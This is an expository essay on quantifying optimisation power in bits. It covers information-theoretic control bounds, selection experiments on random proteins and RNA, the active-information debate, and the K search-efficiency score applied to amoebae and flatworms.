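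Observing one bit therefore makes a difference of 3.5 bits between two agents facing the same lock. The theorem still holds because the blind maximum is 0 bits rather than −2.5. A blind agent reaches 0 if the lock's setting is certain from the beginning, since it can enter that setting and keep the entropy at 0.

An agent can also use much more information than the theorem requires. Suppose the lock stays where it is after a wrong guess, and all 32 settings are equally likely at first. An agent reads the first four of the setting's five binary digits and guesses that the last is 1. This reduces the entropy by 2.17 bits, from 5 to 2.83. A blind agent could reduce it by at most 1 bit, so an observer who knows only the entropies can conclude that the agent has at least 1.17 bits of mutual information, although it actually has 4.

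The blind maximum can be negative if every available action adds uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd consider the logistic map, $x_{n+1} = r x_n(1-x_n)$, which behaves chaotically for many values of *r*. A controller can slightly adjust *r* at each step. If every allowed value at least doubles small errors on average, a blind controller loses at least 1 bit per step. Just to keep *x* within an interval of a given width, a sighted controller has to gather at least 1 bit per step by measuring *x* to within half that width.

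### Entropy and preferences

An agent that forces the switch to 0 and destroys the world also removes one bit of entropy. The theorem does not distinguish this agent from the one that saves the world, because entropy depends only on how probable the outcomes are, not on how good they are.

Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that control takes more than limiting entropy, but they describe the ability to limit it as a prerequisite. An agent needs that ability to hold a system in a fixed state, but not to reach preferred outcomes in general. An agent that turns a guaranteed disaster into one of eight equally likely good outcomes adds 3 bits of entropy. Someone playing rock-paper-scissors against a skilled opponent should also be as unpredictable as possible.

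The Touchette–Lloyd theorem covers only the entropy part of Wentworth's average description length, not the other part, which is the divergence from a model that favours what the agent likes. It can therefore fail to show that an agent knows something even when the agent clearly does. Suppose that rain and sunshine are equally likely, and that someone has to run an errand with an umbrella if it rains and without one if it doesn't. A person who always gets this right must know something about the weather. But a person who always stays at home also produces a completely predictable result, without looking at the sky. The blind maximum is therefore already 1 bit, so the theorem does not show that the first person knows anything.

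Simply replacing entropy with expected utility doesn't solve the problem. A policy's expected gain is an average over pairs of a starting state and an action, so at least one pair has a gain at least as large as the average. A blind agent that always takes that pair's action achieves this gain when it begins in that pair's starting state. If the blind maximum is taken over every possible starting state, no sighted agent can exceed it. With a lock, for example, the blind agent gets credit for the starting state in which the password happens to be the one it always enters.

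### Bits lost over a distance

Most of what agents want lies at the end of a chain of causes, such as when someone types a message, a server passes it on, and a reader acts on it. Wentworth proved that the number of bits of optimisation cannot increase along such a chain. He measures the bits as the KL divergence between the actual distribution and a reference distribution, which is the baseline for the whole chain.

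Let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be two neighbouring links, and let *D* be the divergence at each link. The actual and reference cases differ only in what the agent does, so *M*₂ responds to any given value of *M*₁ in the same way in both. The divergence of the pair is then just *D*(*M*₁), because *M*₂ adds no further difference. We can also calculate the divergence of the pair in the other order, starting with *D*(*M*₂) and adding the average divergence of *M*₁ once *M*₂ is known. This second term is never negative, so

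$$D(M_1) \ge D(M_2).$$

For example, suppose an agent sends an "on" signal and the reference is an even chance of "on" or "off". The signal's divergence from the reference is 1 bit. If each relay in the chain reverses the signal one time in ten, the divergence is 0.53 bits after one relay, 0.32 after two and 0.20 after three.

The proof requires all the agent's influence to pass through each link. If the agent also phones the person at the far end, the bound must include the call. The bound limits only the divergence, so a single outcome can still score high by luck.

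One reader applied the theorem to an online game that accepts 10,000 binary inputs per second, or 36 million in an hour. In that hour, no player can guarantee an event that random inputs would cause with a probability below 2⁻³⁶ ⁰⁰⁰ ⁰⁰⁰. Another reader objected that a game without a player receives no inputs rather than random ones. If the reference player never presses a key, a single key press makes the divergence infinite and the theorem sets no limit.

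Armstrong's idiot king example depends on the reference in the same way. The king orders a bridge and gets one, which would otherwise have happened once in 1,024 cases, so the result is worth 10 bits. If he could give 1,024 different orders and the reference king picks one at random, choosing the bridge order is also worth 10 bits, enough to account for the result. If the reference king picks at random between "build" and "don't build", the order is worth only 1 bit, but so is the bridge, because a random king would get one about half of the time.

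In a harder case, someone sends a few lines of code to a distant server, and the code starts a superintelligence that reshapes the world. The message is short, so it carries few bits. Wentworth accepted the example but said that the sender would need more bits to choose what the superintelligence aims for. Without them, the sender cannot steer the world to a specific target unless that outcome was already fairly likely.

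### What one observed bit can unlock

The flip-or-leave switch suggests that each observed bit allows at most one extra bit of optimisation, an even simpler rule than the Touchette–Lloyd theorem. Wentworth posed this as a conjecture and asked for a proof or a disproof. His measure of optimisation does not favour any particular goal. Someone gives the agent a random goal, and the agent chooses its actions using the goal and whatever it can observe. The number of bits of optimisation is the most information about the goal that another person could get from the outcome alone.

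With the flip-or-leave switch, a blind agent has 0 bits of optimisation power, because the final position is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the agent wants. A sighted agent can put the switch in whichever position it wants, so it has 1 bit. Observing one bit therefore adds exactly one bit of optimisation power, as the conjecture predicts.

A password lock is a counterexample to the rule. Suppose an agent submits a 50-bit password and a million-bit message. The outcome is the message if the password is correct and a string of zeros otherwise. An agent that hasn't seen the password guesses it once in 2⁵⁰ tries, so it has about a billionth of a bit of optimisation power. An agent that has seen it has about a million bits. Observing 50 bits therefore adds about a million bits of optimisation power, or 20,000 for each bit observed. Wentworth accepted this as a disproof and credited a reader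 whose earlier attempts had led to it.

A single observed bit can do the same. Suppose the agent submits a string of 101 binary digits, which gets through only if its last digit matches a hidden bit. An agent that sees the hidden bit can always match it and choose the other 100 digits freely, so it has about 100 bits of optimisation power. An agent that can't see it gets its string through half of the time, so it has about 50. With a string of 1,001 digits, seeing the hidden bit would add about 500 bits.

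Since the gain has no fixed limit, Wentworth asked how large it could be compared with what a blind agent achieves. Observing one bit squares the number of policies, because the agent can choose one action for each value of the bit. With 1,024 actions, a blind agent has 1,024 deterministic policies (10 bits) and a sighted one has 1,024² (20 bits). A blind agent can also guess the observation and act as if the guess were right. Both arguments suggest that one observed bit can roughly double the number of bits an agent achieves. Doubling is not quite the limit, however, because in the switch example a blind agent achieves 0 bits and a sighted one achieves more than 0.

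We can turn the guessing argument into a proof. Let *C*₀ be the number of bits the agent would have if everyone knew that the hidden bit was 0, and let *C*₁ be the number if everyone knew it was 1. A sighted agent has at most the larger of these, because telling the other person the hidden bit as well can't reduce what they learn about the goal. Now consider a blind agent that always acts as if the hidden bit were 0. If both values are equally likely, it is right half of the time. The other person's ignorance of the hidden bit costs at most 1 bit, so the blind agent has at least *C*₀/2 − 1 bits. The same holds for *C*₁, and therefore

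$$C_{\text{sighted}} \le 2\,C_{\text{blind}} + 2.$$

When an agent observes *k* equally unpredictable bits, the same reasoning gives a limit of 2ᵏ(*C*(blind) + *k*). The original conjecture is therefore false, and the limit grows roughly exponentially with *k*.

It is less clear how often such large gains occur in the real world. One reader thought locks were artificial, and that if the whole world worked like one, we would have magic. Another replied that a few facts often make large gains possible, such as Maxwell's equations in electronics, or the right catalyst for making ammonia, which is used in fertiliser and explosives. The first reader answered that these are facts about the laws of nature rather than the state of the world. A chemist who knows the catalyst still needs to know that a particular tank contains the right gas.

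The same reader later modelled the world as a single string of binary digits that changes by reversible rules. Even in this model, a short password can give control over any number of digits. But the agent also has to know the rules, and writing out the rules for a lock step by step takes more bits than the lock lets it control. The agent gains only if the rules are regular enough to have a short description, as the laws of physics are. Someone must also have built the lock. A thief who steals a 40-bit password to a rich player's game account can do a lot with it, but only because the player spent a long time getting rich. Nobody in the discussion found a definition of a "natural" environment that would show whether locks are rare.

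### What an optimal policy reveals

The Touchette–Lloyd theorem concerns a single action and what the agent knows about the system's current state. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) study how much the policy of an agent that acts many times reveals about how its environment works.

An environment in their model has *n* states, and the agent can take any of *m* actions in each. Taking an action in a state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. An observer who doesn't know these probabilities learns which policy is optimal, and this gives the observer exactly

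$$n \log_2 m$$

bits about the environment. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 20 bits.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The agent always sees which state it is in. It has no memory and does not act at random, so it takes the same action whenever it is in the same state.
- The reward depends only on the state and is not the same in every state. The observer knows which reward function the policy maximises.
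- The agent maximises its expected reward over a fixed number of steps, over an unlimited future in which later rewards count for less, or as a long-run average. If there is only one step, the agent must also have some chance of starting in each state.
- The observer begins with all possible sets of transition probabilities equally likely. Other beliefs also work if they would stay the same after someone swapped the labels of the actions in any of the states.
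- The policy is exactly optimal, and not merely good.

A deterministic policy picks one of *m* actions in each of *n* states, so there are *m*ⁿ policies. Harwood and colleagues compare two policies by swapping the effects of their chosen actions in every state where the policies differ. This turns every environment in which the first policy is optimal into one in which the second is, and vice versa. The swap does not change how probable the environments are, so every policy is equally likely to be optimal. Ties have probability 0, so learning the optimal policy narrows the environments down to a fraction 1/*m*ⁿ of the total. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 policies, or 2²⁰.

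Those 20 bits are a small part of a full description of the environment. It has 360 independent transition probabilities, and each can be any value from 0 to 1. The policy shows only which of the four actions is best in each state, which takes 2 bits per state. It does not show how much better that action is or where it leads.

Without the symmetry, the policy can reveal less. Suppose that one of two buttons forces the switch to 1 and the other forces it to 0, but the observer doesn't know which is which. There are two states and two actions, so the formula gives 2 bits. But each button has the same effect from either position, so the best policy always presses the same one, and learning which one gives the observer only 1 bit. A deterministic policy of this kind can reveal at most *n* log₂ *m* bits, whatever the observer's initial beliefs.

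### Whether a high score implies knowledge

None of these results shows that an agent with a high score must know much. An agent that forces 100 switches to 1 scores 100 bits against random positions, and it can do this without looking at any of them. It does have to press the right buttons, but the person who wired the buttons may have made that easy.

A stronger conclusion is possible if we choose the baseline carefully. Suppose that an agent always succeeds at some task, while the best blind agent succeeds with probability *q*. Wentworth's result about chains then gives

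$$-\log_2 q \le I(X;A).$$

The first link is the pair of the initial state and the action, and the second is success or failure. The reference agent takes each action as often as the original agent, but without regard to the state. The divergence at the first link is then the mutual information between state and action. If the original agent always succeeds, the divergence at the second link is at least −log₂ *q*, because the reference agent is blind to the state and succeeds with a probability of at most *q*. With the best blind agent as the baseline, −log₂ *q* is also the optimisation power of a success, so the original agent's score can't exceed the information its actions carry about the state.

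The person with the umbrella must therefore have at least 1 bit of information about the weather, since someone who has to go out knowing nothing about it dresses suitably only half of the time. An agent that sometimes fails needs less information. If the best agent without information succeeds once in 1,024 tries, succeeding every time requires 10 bits and succeeding 95 per cent of the time requires 9.2.

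This also explains how observing 50 bits can give such a large gain with the lock. If the agent wants to get one particular million-bit message through, success scores 1,000,050 bits against random strings. But a blind agent could submit the right message with a guessed password and succeed once in 2⁵⁰ tries. Against that baseline, success scores 50 bits, exactly as many as the agent had to observe. Similarly, each timely arrival at the airport scored 10 bits against random turns. If the best fixed route would get the car there on time half the time, a driver who always arrives on time needs information about that day's roads for only 1 of those bits.

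The other 9 bits come from having a good route, and the result about optimal policies concerns this kind of knowledge. But an agent can have an optimal policy without knowing anything of the kind. A policy drawn at random from the 1,048,576 in the example has a small chance of being optimal. If it is, an observer who is told so still learns 20 bits about the environment, although the agent got the policy by luck. An agent that is optimal in *every* environment it enters can't be succeeding by luck, because its policy has to change with the environment. The information may still have come from a programmer who studied each environment and wrote the policy for it.

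## Laboratory counts of working molecules among random ones

Confirming a score of 11 bits for MacDermott's robot would take about 6,100 rooms without the robot. Chemists can measure much smaller probabilities, because one test tube holds trillions of random molecules. They make a random mixture as the baseline, pick out the molecules that can do a particular job, and estimate what share of the original mixture could do it.

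### Functional information

Proteins and RNA molecules are chains. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, and RNA is a chain of nucleotides, which come in four. The sequence of a chain largely determines how it folds and what it can do. In 2003 the biochemist Jack Szostak proposed measuring how rare a working sequence is, and called the result functional information. Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, define it as

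$$I(E_x) = -\log_2 F(E_x),$$

where *E*ₓ is how well a sequence performs some function *x*, and *F*(*E*ₓ) is the fraction of all possible sequences that perform it at least that well.

This is the formula for optimisation power with equally likely outcomes, except that sequences replace outcomes and a ranking by function replaces the preference ordering. No agent has to hold this ranking, because how tightly a molecule binds doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

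Hazen and colleagues illustrate the measure with messages to a fire brigade. They guess that about 1,000 strings of ten letters, such as FIREONMAIN, would bring a fire engine to roughly the right place. That is one string in 1.4 × 10¹¹, or 37 bits. Allowing longer strings need not raise the score. A string that begins with FIREATMAINSTANDMAPLEST works whatever letters follow, so adding more letters increases the number of possible strings without changing the share that work. Armstrong's printer, by contrast, scored more with every extra digit because only one number counted as a success.

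An exact score requires knowing how well every possible sequence works, which is rarely feasible. Hazen and colleagues had to rely on samples even for computer programs. They used Avida, a system in which small programs normally copy themselves, mutate and compete, but they generated the programs at random instead of letting them evolve. About one in 1,000 programs with around 100 instructions could do at least one logical or arithmetical operation, which corresponds to a score of about 10 bits. A sample of 10 million programs can't directly measure frequencies below one in 10 million, so it can't support a score above about 23 bits.

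Hazen and colleagues also ranked programs of 300 instructions by how many times each performed a particular logical operation. In every run, the number of bits jumped between 48 and 49 repetitions and again between 58 and 59. They suggest that programs solve the problem in several distinct ways, each with its own maximum number of repetitions. Once a common type reaches its maximum, only rarer types can do better, so requiring one more repetition sharply increases the number of bits.

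### Random proteins that bind ATP

Keefe and Szostak (2001), in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, searched for proteins that bind ATP, a molecule that cells use to carry energy. They started with 6 × 10¹² proteins, each a chain of 80 random amino acids. Each protein stayed attached to the piece of RNA that encoded it, so they could copy and read the sequences of the proteins that bound ATP.

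Keefe and Szostak passed random proteins through a column containing ATP, kept the ones that stuck, copied them and repeated the process. After eight rounds, 6.2 per cent of the proteins bound to the column, according to Brem's *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins* (2001). The search produced four new kinds of ATP-binding protein, unrelated to each other or to any known biological protein. Keefe and Szostak estimated that about one random sequence in 10¹¹ binds ATP, which gives 36.5 bits.

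This figure is rough. Four successes among 6 × 10¹² proteins would be one in 1.5 × 10¹², or 40.4 bits, but a selection can lose working molecules, so four is only a minimum. The uncertainty looks small in bits because a fifteenfold difference in the share changes the score by less than 4 bits. Brem points out that proteins from the first eight rounds seem to have used their attached RNA to bind ATP. If so, proteins that work on their own are rarer than one in 10¹¹ and score more than 36.5 bits.

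The score also applies only to the strength of binding that the column required. Keefe and Szostak later mutated the surviving proteins and selected again, after which 34 per cent bound to the column. The best of these had a dissociation constant of 100 nanomolar, meaning that half of its molecules hold ATP when free ATP is at 100 nanomolar. A lower constant means tighter binding. Random proteins that bind this tightly may be much rarer than one in 10¹¹, but Keefe and Szostak did not count them.

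In ASBMB's *Close to a miracle*, Szostak says that "getting function from randomness is hard". Yet if one in 10¹¹ proteins works, the original library would have contained about 60 working proteins before the first round of selection. Chance alone would have produced them, and each would have scored at least 36.5 bits. Selection was needed to find them among the trillions that did not work, much as best-of-*N* selection finds a high-scoring candidate without improving any candidate.

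### The cost of tighter binding

Szostak's laboratory also studied how quickly working molecules become rarer as the standard rises. Davis and Szostak (2002), in *Isolation of high-affinity GTP aptamers from partially structured RNA libraries*, looked for RNA molecules that bind GTP, a relative of ATP. They found 11 distinct structures, with dissociation constants from 8 micromolar down to 9 nanomolar, an almost 900-fold range.

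Carothers, Oestreich and colleagues (2004), in *Informational Complexity and Functional Activity of RNA Structures*, measured how many bits it takes to specify each structure. They made many variants of each molecule and selected those that still worked, instead of counting successes in a random library. If only one of the four nucleotides works at some position, a random nucleotide has a one-in-four chance of being right, so the position counts for 2 bits. If two work equally well, it counts for 1 bit, and if any will do, 0.

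One of the 11 molecules is 41 nucleotides long and takes about 45 bits to specify. Its GTP-binding region has 15 positions, of which eleven must hold one particular nucleotide, one can hold either of two, and three can hold any. Stretches in the rest of the molecule must pair with each other, which also restricts the sequence.

Across the 11 molecules, binding GTP ten times more tightly took about 10 more bits, equivalent to fixing five more nucleotides. Those 10 bits make a structure about 1,000 times rarer among random sequences. On this trend, the strongest GTP binder needs about 30 more bits than the weakest, which makes it about a billion times rarer. Two RNA molecules that join other pieces of RNA showed the same relationship between activity and bits.

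For these molecules, binding improved fairly steadily with extra bits. The definition doesn't guarantee this, as shown by Armstrong's example of an AI with ten thousand bits for a slightly better solution. The rate may also differ between targets. In *Solution structure of an informationally complex high-affinity RNA aptamer to GTP*, Carothers, Davis and colleagues compared the 45-bit molecule with one that binds ATP and needs about 35 bits. The 45-bit molecule binds its target 80 times more tightly, a improvement that would take about 19 extra bits on the GTP trend, rather than 10. They concluded that most of the improvement came from contacts that hold the RNA in shape, not from more contacts with the target.

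Specifying one structure can take more bits than the function requires. Suppose one structure takes 60 bits to specify, but 1,000 different structures of equal rarity bind just as tightly. A random molecule is then 1,000 times as likely to work, so the functional information is only about 50 bits. Carothers and Szostak (2006), in *In Vitro Selection of Functional Oligonucleotides and the Origins of Biochemical Activity*, use this idea to explain why several of the GTP binders turned up. Each was so complex that it was very unlikely to be in the library, but there may be so many complex solutions that the library was certain to contain a few.

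The library's design also helped. Half of the 5 × 10¹⁴ molecules were entirely random, and the other half had a stable loop built into the middle, with 26 random nucleotides on either side. Six of the seven tightest binders came from the half with the loop. Carothers and Szostak estimate that the loop made highly active molecules 250 to 1,000 times more likely. The same molecule would therefore score 8 to 10 bits less against the partly designed half than against the random one, because the designers had already made such molecules more likely.

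### How natural selection gains bits

Selection can produce better molecules than the best one in a random library because it can improve on molecules that already work. Copying introduces random errors, most of which make no difference or do harm. The few helpful ones become more common because the molecules carrying them leave more copies, and later errors arise in these improved versions. No step requires a plan or knowledge of the final result.

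The simplest model has no mutation or mating. Each generation, the better half of a large population survives and every survivor leaves two identical copies. The survivors of the first generation come from the best half of the original population, those of the second from the best quarter, and those of the tenth from the best 1/1,024. Each generation therefore adds 1 bit. The KL divergence of the surviving half from the population before selection is also exactly 1 bit.

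Selection can yield more bits per round when it keeps a smaller fraction of the molecules. In Keefe and Szostak's experiment, the share of working proteins rose from about one in 10¹¹ to 6.2 per cent in eight rounds, an increase of 32.5 bits, or about 4 bits per round. A chemist can discard nearly all the molecules and copy the rest back up to trillions, but if each organism leaves only two offspring, the population shrinks when more than half of them are lost on average.

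Mating changes the limit more fundamentally because it can combine improvements that arose in different individuals. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* credits the physicist David MacKay with showing that populations can gain information through selection faster when they recombine their genes than when they reproduce without mating.

For example, suppose a genome has 10,000 sites, each with a good or a bad version, equally common at first. An organism does better the more good versions it has. The average organism has 5,000, and the better half of the population averages about 5,040. Without mating, keeping the better half for 25 generations leaves only descendants of the best one in 34 million. They average about 5,280 good versions and score about 26 bits against random genomes. If mating shuffles the sites completely, each generation can gain roughly another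 40 good versions. After 25 generations the average is about 5,990, which scores about 290 bits on the same measure.

The number of deaths is the same in both cases. With mating, selection changes each site only slightly (in the first generation, the good version rises from 50 to 50.4 per cent), but the changes add up across 10,000 sites. If survival depended on a single site, the first generation would remove every bad version and gain 1 bit, and further selection would gain nothing.

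*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) replaces the one-bit rule with a general bound on how much information selection can add per generation. It measures information by how far selection shapes a population's DNA or traits. Selection works only if fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring, varies between individuals. The paper shows that selection needs the least variation in fitness per bit when it acts weakly on each site, which suits traits that depend on many genes with small effects.

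The same holds for keeping information that selection has already gained, since mutation constantly erodes it. In the example with 10,000 sites, suppose each site has a 1 per cent chance per generation of switching to its other version. As good versions become more common, mutation destroys more of them each generation. Progress stops at about 6,800 good versions, where selection is just strong enough to replace those lost.

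### Active information and the argument for design

If natural selection does so much better than blind search, one can ask where its advantage comes from. Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, measure this advantage and call it active information. Let *p* be the probability that a blind search finds a target and *q* the probability that some other search does. The active information is

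$$-\log_2 p - (-\log_2 q) = \log_2 \frac{q}{p}.$$

The first term measures how hard the problem is for a blind search, and the second measures how hard it still is for the better search. If the chance of success rises from 1/1,024 to 1/2, the active information is 10 − 1 = 9 bits. A search that does worse than a blind one has negative active information.

One example is a program by the biologist Richard Dawkins that evolves a random string into METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. It repeatedly copies a string with random errors and keeps the copy that matches the phrase best. With 26 letters and a space, a random string of 28 characters has a one in 2¹³³ chance of matching the phrase. The program eventually succeeds every time, so it has 133 bits of active information. The source of that information is easy to find here, because Dawkins put the phrase into the program.

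Dembski and Marks argue that every successful search in a large space needs such help. According to their conservation theorems, which resemble the no-free-lunch theorem, a search can beat blind search on average only by using information about the target or the structure of the space. In *The Search for a Search* (2010), they ask where this help comes from and treat finding a good search as a search itself. Dembski presents their work as support for intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause shaped living things. He was still applying the argument to the origins of life in 2026, in Intelligent Design the Future's *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins*.

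Critics have disputed both the framework and its application to evolution. Erik (2007), in *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"*, notes that Dembski and Marks take the search space and a fixed target as given. Evolution does not aim for one particular sequence, although Dawkins's program does. In the laboratory experiment, too, the ATP column kept anything that stuck to it, and four unrelated kinds of protein did. Treating one of those sequences as the target afterwards would make the search look far harder than it was. There are about 10¹⁰⁴ proteins of 80 amino acids, so finding a particular one would score 346 bits instead of 36.5.

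*Fitness surfaces and searches* (Felsenstein and English, 2015) replies to a later version of the argument. A fitness surface represents each possible genome as a point on a landscape, with fitter genomes higher up. The conservation theorems average over all possible landscapes, nearly all of which lack useful slopes. But a real protein with one changed amino acid is physically almost the same protein and often does the same job, so ordinary physics and chemistry can supply slopes that selection can climb.

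The laboratory evidence supports this, though not in every case. Carothers and Szostak describe how researchers took an RNA molecule that joins other RNA molecules and improved it in stages until it could copy 14 nucleotides of an RNA template. They also cite two RNA molecules with different shapes and functions, connected by a path of small mutations along which the molecules keep working. But in another experiment, a library built around an ATP-binding RNA was no better than a random one as a source of molecules that use ATP in a chemical reaction, even though binding ATP is part of that task.

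Dembski and Marks could still ask why the laws of physics produce any slopes. Active information can't settle this, because calculating how improbable a helpful landscape is requires a probability distribution over possible landscapes, and giving them all equal weight is an assumption about the baseline. Even if the laws are improbable, a further argument is needed to show that a designer is more likely to have produced them than anything else.

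In the test-tube experiments, people chose the function and built the apparatus, although they did not know which sequences would work. Functional information can also be measured in systems where nobody chooses anything. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* applies it to sand dunes, which wind can build, and uses the force needed to disrupt a dune as the measure of function. If only one arrangement of sand in a million withstands a given wind, a dune that withstands it scores about 20 bits.

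## Cells and animals compared with random search

Chemists can test trillions of random molecules, but nobody can test every way a cell might move or every way a worm might respond to a poison. Comparing an organism with chance therefore usually means estimating how long a random search would have taken. Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (2025), turn such estimates into a score called search efficiency, or *K*. (It is unrelated to the *K* in Kosoy's measure, which is the length of a program.)

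Robert Chis-Ciure, who studies consciousness, and Michael Levin, a biologist who works on regeneration, propose *K* as a measure of intelligence for organisms with or without brains. Critics such as the philosopher Fred Adams object that words like "learning" and "decision" are only metaphors when biologists apply them to cells. Chis-Ciure and Levin hope to move the argument away from definitions by quantifying intelligence.

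### How to calculate *K*

The calculation starts from a problem space with five parts:

- States: the configurations that matter to the problem, including the starting states and the goal states.
- Operators: the elementary moves from one state to another, each with a cost.
- Constraints: the moves that are physically impossible.
- Evaluation: a function that scores states by how good they are for the organism.
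- Horizon: how many steps ahead the organism can take into account.

Let τ(blind) be the average cost for a random walker to reach any goal state, and τ(agent) the organism's average cost. The random walker has the same moves, costs and constraints as the organism. Then

$$K = \log_{10} \frac{\tau_{\text{blind}}}{\tau_{\text{agent}}}.$$

An organism that does no better than the random walker has a *K* of 0. Each additional unit of *K* equals log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, and means that the organism reaches the goal with a tenth of the resources.

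*K* is closely related to optimisation power if the random search consists of independent tries, because such a search needs 2ᵇ tries on average to reach a goal worth *b* bits. If an organism succeeds on its first try and uses the same resources per try as the random search, its *K*, converted to bits, equals its optimisation power. Needing four tries on average lowers *K* by 2 bits, and using eight times the resources per try lowers it by another 3. When the resources per try are equal, *K* in bits is the same as Dembski and Marks's active information.

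Because *K* accounts for the resources a search uses, it avoids Tyler's complaint that exhaustive search gets the highest score. On average, trying every possibility once finds a single target about halfway through the list, and random tries with repetition take twice as long. Exhaustive search therefore has a *K* of only 0.3, or 1 bit, however large the space is.

But a random walker's tries are not independent, because each step starts where the last one ended. Suppose a walker on a line has to reach either of the two points ten steps from where it starts. If it flips a coin to choose each step, it has a 2/1,024 chance of getting there in ten steps, so going straight there scores 9 bits of optimisation power. If the random walker can keep going until it arrives, it needs 100 steps on average. That is ten times as many as the direct route, so *K* is 1, or 3.3 bits.

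Chis-Ciure and Levin also write that *K* adds up across independent stages of a search if the overall cost ratio is the product of the stages' ratios. That condition often fails. Suppose a random searcher needs 1,000 units for each of two stages and an organism needs 10, so that each stage has a *K* of 2. If both searchers finish one stage before starting the next, the totals are 2,000 and 20, and the overall *K* is 2 rather than 4. If the random searcher has to get both stages right at once, it needs 1,000,000 units, while an organism that can solve them separately still needs 20, which gives a *K* of 4.7.

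### An amoeba following a chemical

The first example is *Dictyostelium discoideum*, an amoeba that crawls towards higher concentrations of a chemical called cyclic AMP. In Chis-Ciure and Levin's description of its problem space, the states are about 500 patches of the cell's surface, and the moves are bulges about 3 micrometres long that the cell pushes out roughly every 15 seconds. The tension of the cell's outer layer limits these bulges, and the evaluation depends on the energy the cell spends. The horizon is about a third of a second, the time cyclic AMP takes to diffuse across the cell.

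Hardly any of this enters the calculation, which needs only a distance, a rate of random movement and a travel time. The distance *L* is 100 micrometres, or ten cell lengths. Without a gradient, the cell spreads out at a rate *D* of 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute, so the average time to cover the distance by chance is roughly

$$\frac{L^2}{D} = \frac{10{,}000}{40} \text{ to } \frac{10{,}000}{30} \text{ minutes},$$

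which is 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. Moving up the gradient takes about 100 seconds. The ratio is between 150 and 200, so *K* is 2.18 to 2.30, or 7.2 to 7.6 bits.

If the food is instead 1 millimetre away and the speeds stay the same, the directed journey takes ten times as long, 1,000 seconds, while the random one takes a hundred times as long because its duration grows with the square of the distance. *K* rises to between 3.18 and 3.30, although the cell has not changed. The distance is realistic, since *Pumilio-dependent localization of mRNAs at the cell front* describes a chamber in which these amoebas can travel a millimetre.

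This contradicts the claim that *K* automatically corrects for task difficulty. Chis-Ciure and Levin reason that random and directed searches both take longer as the problem space grows, but here the two times grow at different rates. *K* rises by one unit with each tenfold increase in distance. *K* also rises if the cell moves more slowly without a gradient, because that slows the random walker but not the directed journey.

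*K* also depends on the space around the cell. Chis-Ciure and Levin note that some formulas for the random walk divide by 2*D* instead of *D*, which would lower *K* to between 1.88 and 2.00. Those formulas give the average time to reach either of two points, one on each side, or a single point if there is a wall directly behind the start. The cell could instead be in a closed channel 1 millimetre long, with food at the end 100 micrometres ahead and 900 micrometres of empty channel behind. A random walker would then spend most of its time behind its starting point and need 142,500 to 190,000 seconds on average to reach the food, which makes *K* about 3.2, as high as for the 1-millimetre journey. If the channel were endless, the average time would be infinite, and so would *K*.

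The travel time of 100 seconds implies a speed of 60 micrometres per minute, which is also generous compared with some other data on the same species. *The Dynamics of Aerotaxis in a Simple Eukaryotic Model* describes tracking software for these cells with a maximum speed set to 10 micrometres per minute. *Approximate Bayesian inference in a model for self-generated gradient collective cell movement* analyses data in which a group of cells crossed most of a 2,500-micrometre plate in 5.5 hours, at less than 8 micrometres per minute. Those cells were responding to oxygen or folate instead of cyclic AMP, so the speeds need not match. At 10 micrometres per minute, *K* would be about 1.4 to 1.5.

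Chis-Ciure and Levin conclude that the score is robust because the uncertainty in *D* changes *K* by less than 0.13. It is robust to that measurement, but the distance, the walls and the speed all make a larger difference. The amoeba clearly follows the gradient much better than chance under any of these assumptions, though the value of 2.2 applies only to one particular journey.

### A flatworm adapting to barium

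The second example is a flatworm that regrows its head in a poisonous solution. Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues (2019), in *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria*, kept *Dugesia japonica* in a solution of barium chloride. Barium blocks potassium channels, the pores through which potassium ions cross cell membranes. About 83 per cent of the worms lost their heads within three days. By day 37 they had grown complete new heads that the barium did not harm. The worms lost their tolerance after 30 days in fresh water, which suggests that they had adjusted the activity of their genes without changing the genes themselves.

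The adapted heads differed from normal ones in the activity of about 2,700 genes, or 1.98 per cent of the sequences measured. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm had to change exactly ten of these genes together. There are 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten genes out of 2,700. They imagine that each of the worm's roughly 100,000 stem cells tries one combination every time it divides, about every 30 hours. Trying every combination would take 5.6 × 10²² rounds, or 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worm took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so *K* is about 21, or 70 bits.

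The experiment measured the 37 days and the 2,700 genes. The ten genes are an assumption, and almost the whole score depends on it:

| Genes that must change together | Possible combinations | Time to try them all | *K* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 million | 46 days | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3.3 billion | 112 years | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 41 million years | 8.6 |
| 10 | 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.9 × 10²⁰ years | 21.3 |
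| 20 | 1.6 × 10⁵⁰ | 5.6 × 10⁴² years | 43.7 |

Nobody knows which row is right, but one result from Emmons-Bell and colleagues suggests that the worm needs only a few changes. When they blocked chloride and calcium channels, the worms' original heads survived the barium without earlier exposure. But one drug can affect channels made by several genes, and keeping an old head may require fewer changes than growing a new one. Still, if blocking one or two kinds of channel is enough to save a head, it's hard to see why the worm should need exactly ten simultaneous changes.

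The calculation also assumes that only one combination works. *K* falls from 21 to 15 if a million work, and to 0 if about one in three million works. Nobody can estimate the share of combinations that work, as Keefe and Szostak did for proteins, because there is no comparable sample of worms with randomly altered gene activity.

The random searcher also gains nothing from a partial solution. Suppose each of the ten changes helped a little by itself, and a cell that found one could pass it on to the others before the next round. With 100,000 cells and 2,700 genes, the cells would try nearly every gene in each round. Ten rounds would take 12.5 days, less than the worm needed, and *K* would be negative.

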